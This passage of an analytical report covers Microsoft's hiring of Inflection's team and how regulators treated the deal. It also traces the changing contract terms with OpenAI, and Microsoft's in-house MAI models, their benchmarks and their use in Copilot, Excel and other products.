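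The CMA wrote that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent", but that some indicated "additional motivations". It listed two and blacked out both. The footnotes attribute them to papers dated 12 March 2024, a week before the announcement. The CMA elsewhere describes these as board papers, so Microsoft's directors saw both motivations before the deal. One appears on the same slide as a passage about where the deal's value lay.

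Nothing published reveals these reasons. Protecting Microsoft against trouble at OpenAI, after the events of November 2023, and keeping the team away from a competitor are both obvious possibilities, but the unredacted words fit either one and many others. Microsoft's official explanation offers one small clue, a sentence that begins with the company's own development of foundation models before the rest is redacted. Nadella's memo had discussed only OpenAI's foundation models. Microsoft evidently thought its own were relevant when it explained the deal to a regulator, though the sentence might have said that they were unimportant.

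The unredacted evidence suggests that Suleyman's team was meant to work on consumer products. The CMA found that the deal let the team continue Inflection's plans for consumer AI. This fits the 2024 memo better than it fits Suleyman's 2026 statement that he had come to create superintelligence. His address to Inflection's employees might settle the question, but the CMA redacted almost every quotation from it and, in several places, the speaker's name. A correction at the end of the decision attributes one redacted wish to Suleyman instead of Microsoft.

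### The other authorities

The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger but never got to examine its effects. It said on 18 September 2024 that Microsoft had acquired everything needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots (European Commission, 2024). The deal was too small for automatic EU review, so the Commission invited member states to refer it, and seven did. On 3 September, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and GRAIL that countries cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves, and all seven then withdrew their requests.

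The Dutch competition authority, ACM, said in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that it had feared the loss of an innovative newcomer whose user base had grown substantially in a short time. The CMA saw almost no growth in early 2024. Both could be right if Pi grew soon after its launch in May 2023 and then stalled, but ACM published no figures. ACM asked for a "call-in power" to examine deals below the usual size limits.

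Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, came closest to the CMA's view. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) described the deal as a de facto takeover of Inflection. German merger law can cover the purchase of a start-up with little revenue if the buyer pays more than €400 million and the start-up has substantial operations in Germany. The deal met the first condition but not the second, because Pi had too few German users. The finding on price puts the deal above roughly $435 million at the time's exchange rate, which is consistent with the $650 million that unnamed sources gave reporters.

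In the United States, the question was whether Microsoft should have notified the government before the deal. The law generally required companies to report acquisitions worth at least $119.5 million. In June 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Trade Commission was asking how and why the companies had negotiated their agreement, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2024). Microsoft told GeekWire that it was confident it had complied with the reporting law.

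The FTC also opened a much broader investigation of Microsoft. Its chair, Lina Khan, personally approved a demand for information before leaving office, and her successor, Andrew Ferguson, inherited the case (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* reports that the investigation continued under him.

Ferguson spoke about license-and-hire deals in January 2026. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department that he had announced an investigation of such deals by large technology companies. The law firm Mintz (2026) wrote more cautiously that he had signaled in an interview that the FTC was watching them more closely. As of 20 February 2026, nearly two years after Microsoft hired Inflection's team, Mintz found little public guidance or litigation on these deals.

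The UK government began to consider limiting the CMA's powers. In March 2025 it said it would consult on reforms to reduce uncertainty about the share of supply and material influence tests, according to Weil. The discussion had not covered the definition of an enterprise, so Weil expected the CMA to keep treating some mass hirings as possible mergers. But the CMA had needed both tests to establish jurisdiction over the Inflection deal, and might not have been able to review it if either had been narrower.

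## How far Microsoft has moved from dependence on OpenAI

Until 28 October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI restricted it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. Microsoft now trains and sells its own foundation models. It uses one in Excel, and Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reports that this model is on par with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks, based on user feedback. But Copilot still sends work to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI brings in about a ninth of Microsoft's revenue.

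### What the contracts allowed

At the start of 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI ran to 2030. Microsoft (2025) said in January that it could use OpenAI's intellectual property in products such as Copilot, and that OpenAI's API, which developers use to build on its models, was exclusive to Azure.

Published accounts differ on what Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had prohibited. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had been barred from developing its own AGI until 2030. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* described a narrower ban, on developing AGI alone with OpenAI's research. The companies' October 2025 announcement fits the wider ban better. Microsoft (2025) wrote that it "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", and it would hardly have needed that permission if it had already been free to pursue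 AGI with its own methods. In both accounts the ban applied to AGI, and it did not stop Microsoft from releasing its own foundation model two months before the contract changed.

The old contract also let OpenAI's board alone decide when AGI had arrived, after which Microsoft risked losing access to newer models. Since October 2025, an independent panel has had to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft's rights to models and products last until 2032 even if AGI comes sooner. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI before AGI is declared, its models must stay within limits on computing power. According to OpenAI, those limits were well above what was used to train the leading models at the time, so they probably constrained Microsoft little at first.

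In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, although OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. After the restructuring, Microsoft held a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion.

Exclusivity lasted another six months. Between the two revisions, the companies said in a joint statement published by Microsoft that API calls arising from OpenAI's work with Amazon would still run on Azure. They dropped that arrangement in an announcement dated 27 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence still ran to 2032 but became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

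In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resold, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own sales, which SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, put at 20%.

| Term | January 2025 | After 28 October 2025 | After 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | To 2030 | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, non-exclusive |
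| Where OpenAI could sell its API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI | Any cloud |
| Revenue sharing | Both companies paid, to 2030 | Continued until a panel verified AGI | Only OpenAI pays, to 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Allowed | No change announced |

Microsoft gained the right to compete with OpenAI in the October revision. The April revision then allowed OpenAI to sell through Microsoft's competitors. Because Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032, it has no urgent need to match them at every task. It can replace them wherever its own models are cheaper and good enough.

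Microsoft still relies on OpenAI for a large share of its revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports, based on Microsoft's quarterly filing, that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of the total. That was more than Microsoft made from either Xbox or search and advertising. Microsoft may need OpenAI less as a supplier than it did in 2024, but losing it as a customer would sharply reduce Microsoft's revenue.

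### From MAI-1 to the superintelligence team

The Information reported in May 2024, less than two months after Nadella's memo, that Microsoft was training a large model called MAI-1 under Suleyman. It reportedly had about 500 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Microsoft first released a model under that name on 28 August 2025, when it opened MAI-1-preview to public testing. It is unclear how closely the two models were related.

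Microsoft AI called MAI-1-preview its first foundation model trained "end-to-end". The division trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, fewer than the 22,000 Suleyman had spoken of having at Inflection. It intended the model for everyday consumer questions and planned to use it for some text tasks in Copilot. MAI-1-preview ranked about 13th on LMArena, a site where people vote between the answers of anonymous models. This was a respectable result for a first attempt, but the model could not replace OpenAI's best.

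Suleyman announced the superintelligence team that November. Its stated goal is "humanist superintelligence", advanced AI that serves people and organisations instead of replacing them. The team's releases have been more practical than its name suggests, and include image generators and a model for spreadsheets.

Microsoft did well with speech and images. It announced its first in-house image generator, MAI-Image-1, in October 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. In April 2026 it began selling MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-Image-2 to developers. In Microsoft's comparison of speech-to-text models, MAI-Transcribe-1 had the lowest error rate in 11 of 25 major languages. MAI-Image-2 had already put Microsoft among the top three text-to-image developers on Arena (formerly LMArena).

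In September 2026 Microsoft AI used *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) to open a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models. It had set out the general approach in June, saying that its models must remain "subordinate technologies under human control" and must not refuse legitimate requests in the name of safety.

### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* introduced seven models at Microsoft's Build conference on 2 June 2026. The most ambitious was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Microsoft released it as a public preview in August.

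MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion, called the active parameters, to process each piece of text. It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of the network is divided into smaller parts, or "experts", and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. The whole model still has to fit in memory, but each answer takes far less computation than it would if every parameter took part.

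According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, the division trained the model without distillation from other companies' models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. It is a quick way to catch up, but Microsoft argued that a model trained by imitation is harder to steer and adapts poorly to new situations. Avoiding distillation also makes commercial sense, because if Microsoft's models learned mainly by copying OpenAI's, Microsoft would need OpenAI's next model to improve its own. Microsoft may still have used OpenAI's research, some of which it has a contractual right to use.

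Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1 against Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model, using professional raters from the data company Surge. The raters judged answers to 1,276 tasks without knowing which model had written them, and preferred MAI-Thinking-1 overall. Microsoft did not give the margin in its launch post, so the preference could have been slight.

The model scored 97.0%, or about one mistake in 30 problems, on AIME 2025, a competition for strong American high-school math students. It scored 94.5% on the 2026 edition. Microsoft described it as "toe-to-toe" with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing and extending real software. Opus was then a larger and more expensive class of model than Sonnet.

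*Microsoft MAI vs Claude* (Pritchard, 2026) notes that Opus 4.6 beat MAI-Thinking-1 on three other tests: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), Terminal Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (an older software test). MAI-Thinking-1 was therefore a strong model for its running cost, but it did not match Anthropic's best model on every test, and Anthropic has since moved on to Opus 5.5.

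### The models of November 2026

Microsoft launched another seven models at its Ignite conference on 17 November 2026. They included coding models, MAI Image 2.7, the security model MAI Cyber 2 Flash, MAI Realtime 1 for spoken conversation and MAI Decision 1.1, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026).

The main release was MAI Code 2. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that it delivers 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price, and 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists the scores behind those percentages.

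| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% |

GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 64.1%. The three averages are close, but MAI Code 2 was more than 14 points behind Opus 5.5 on SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov associates with complex work across a whole codebase. Microsoft noted that it had not yet tuned the model for long tasks that an AI agent carries out alone. It also ran the tests inside GitHub Copilot, its own coding assistant, where it had trained its previous coding model. If it trained MAI Code 2 there too, the model would have had some advantage.

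The price comparison depends on a temporary discount. Until 17 May 2027, Microsoft charges $0.50 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends to MAI Code 2, and $2.50 per million that the model produces. Both prices then double. A typical test task cost $0.31 with MAI Code 2 and $6.31 with Opus 5.5, so at full price Microsoft's model would still cost about a tenth as much. The advantage over OpenAI is much less secure, because if Microsoft used the discounted price in that comparison too, MAI Code 2 would go from 40% of the price of GPT-6.1 Sol to about 80% when the discount ends.

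Microsoft reported that the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash performed as well as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* puts it 12% ahead of Claude Haiku 5.5 at a fifth of the cost. MAI Cyber 2 Flash beat GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, on a cybersecurity test at less than 2% of the cost per task. But Microsoft's headline comparison for MAI Code 2 was with Sol, a cheaper model than Astra.

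There is less independent evidence about Microsoft's coding models than about its other models, although coding is where it most directly challenges OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked MAI-Transcribe-1.5 third for accuracy, and Arena's voters ranked MAI-Image-2.5 second for editing images. Artificial Analysis had not yet listed MAI Code 2 when Aleinikov wrote on 19 November.

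### The model trained with a quarter of the computing power

In October 2026 several outlets reported that Suleyman had told staff that a Microsoft model beat OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power. The original source was Business Insider's coverage of a staff meeting on 15 October. *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), summarises that coverage and identifies the model as MAI-Base-2. Microsoft AI (2026) had announced the model earlier the same day. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active.

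Suleyman's remark was narrower than some of the headlines. He was comparing Microsoft's base model with the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Base models have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into useful assistants. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, described a model that outperformed a partner's "flagship system", which would be a much bigger achievement. Suleyman also told staff that Microsoft had made the comparison privately, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models. Outsiders would therefore find the result hard to check, and Microsoft could probably make the comparison only because of its partnership with OpenAI.

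On 22 November, Suleyman published a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's base model (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*). He was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had just proposed that AI companies report how well their models predict text on a common test, where lower scores are better. On the same scale, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8. Suleyman described his model as "in the same ballpark" as the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, a more modest claim than he had made to staff five weeks earlier. The model is still a large advance on MAI-1-preview, and it puts Microsoft fairly close behind OpenAI in base-model training.

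Microsoft did not offer MAI-Base-2 to customers in November. It may have used the model to build MAI Code 2 or another of that month's releases, but the connection is unclear.

### Which products use Microsoft's models

GitHub Copilot has made the most visible use of MAI models. Microsoft added MAI-Code-1-Flash to Copilot in June 2026 and reported in July that millions of developers were using it. Developers accepted its code about 10% more often than code from two small rival models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Copilot now also offers MAI Code 2, alongside other companies' models.

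In Excel, Microsoft uses a version of MAI-Code-1-Flash that it trained further on spreadsheet work. Microsoft compared its tuned Excel model with GPT-5.4 in June and with the newer GPT-5.6 by late July. The July model is small enough to run on Nvidia's older A100 chips, which lowers the cost considerably. But Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that put early volumes at only tens of thousands of prompts a week. Copilot then had around 20 million paying business users, so even 100,000 prompts a week would have been one for every 200 users.

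Microsoft mostly uses its own models for speech and images. MAI-Image-2.5 generates pictures in PowerPoint and edits photos in OneDrive, and MAI-Voice-1 reads out Copilot's daily news summaries and podcasts. The Stack reported in June that MAI-Transcribe-1.5 handled transcription for Teams, but Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* (2026) still described that change as a plan in July, so Microsoft was probably introducing the model gradually. Microsoft also said in July that it was training models for Outlook, PowerPoint and Copilot Chat.

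OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still do much of the other work. Copilot now chooses among OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft models for each task in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, according to Parekh's account of reporting by The Information. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying for Anthropic's models in the summer of 2025, when customers were complaining about Copilot's work in Excel and PowerPoint. "At the time, that was heresy," he recalled. Microsoft reduced its dependence on OpenAI partly by buying from Anthropic before its own models were ready for this work.

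Cost seems to be driving the next stage of Microsoft's move away from OpenAI. In *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, Suleyman (2026) urged companies to weigh performance against price. Microsoft has followed that advice in its own products by using small MAI models for common tasks. It is unclear how much of Copilot's work each company's models do, so nobody outside Microsoft can say how much it would lose without OpenAI's models. The loss would probably be large, though much smaller than in 2024.

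### Was the hiring a hedge from the start?

Microsoft may have hired Suleyman's team in 2024 to protect itself against trouble at OpenAI. Or it may have wanted a better consumer business, and had the team start building frontier models only once its contract with OpenAI allowed it.

The dates best support the hedge explanation. The Information reported on MAI-1 within weeks of the team's arrival. When Microsoft AI released MAI-1-preview in August 2025, it wrote that it had been building the foundation for its plans "since last year", meaning 2024. The October 2025 contract cannot have started the programme, which already had a working model by then. Microsoft also had a strong motive, because OpenAI had nearly collapsed four months before the hiring.

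Microsoft's later accounts are not consistent, however. Microsoft AI's 2026 post *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* says that the division set out to develop its own models "a year ago", or in 2025. Taken literally, that would be too late for MAI-1-preview, which Microsoft must have begun training before August 2025. The phrase may refer to the current family of models, or it may be rounded.

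The consumer explanation fits what Microsoft did with the team at first. Nadella gave Suleyman Copilot, Bing and Edge, and the CMA found that the deal let the team continue Inflection's consumer plans. Even MAI-1-preview was a consumer model. In April 2025 Suleyman was content to follow the leading companies for the time being. He announced the superintelligence team only after Microsoft's contract with OpenAI changed.

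The two explanations overlap, because a company that wants its own consumer assistant has good reason to train a model for it, and that model also offers some protection if a supplier fails. Most likely, Microsoft wanted both from the beginning, on a modest scale, and added superintelligence to its aims only when the new contract allowed it to pursue AGI. The two "additional motivations" that the CMA blacked out may show whether protection against OpenAI was the main reason for the hiring or a useful extra.
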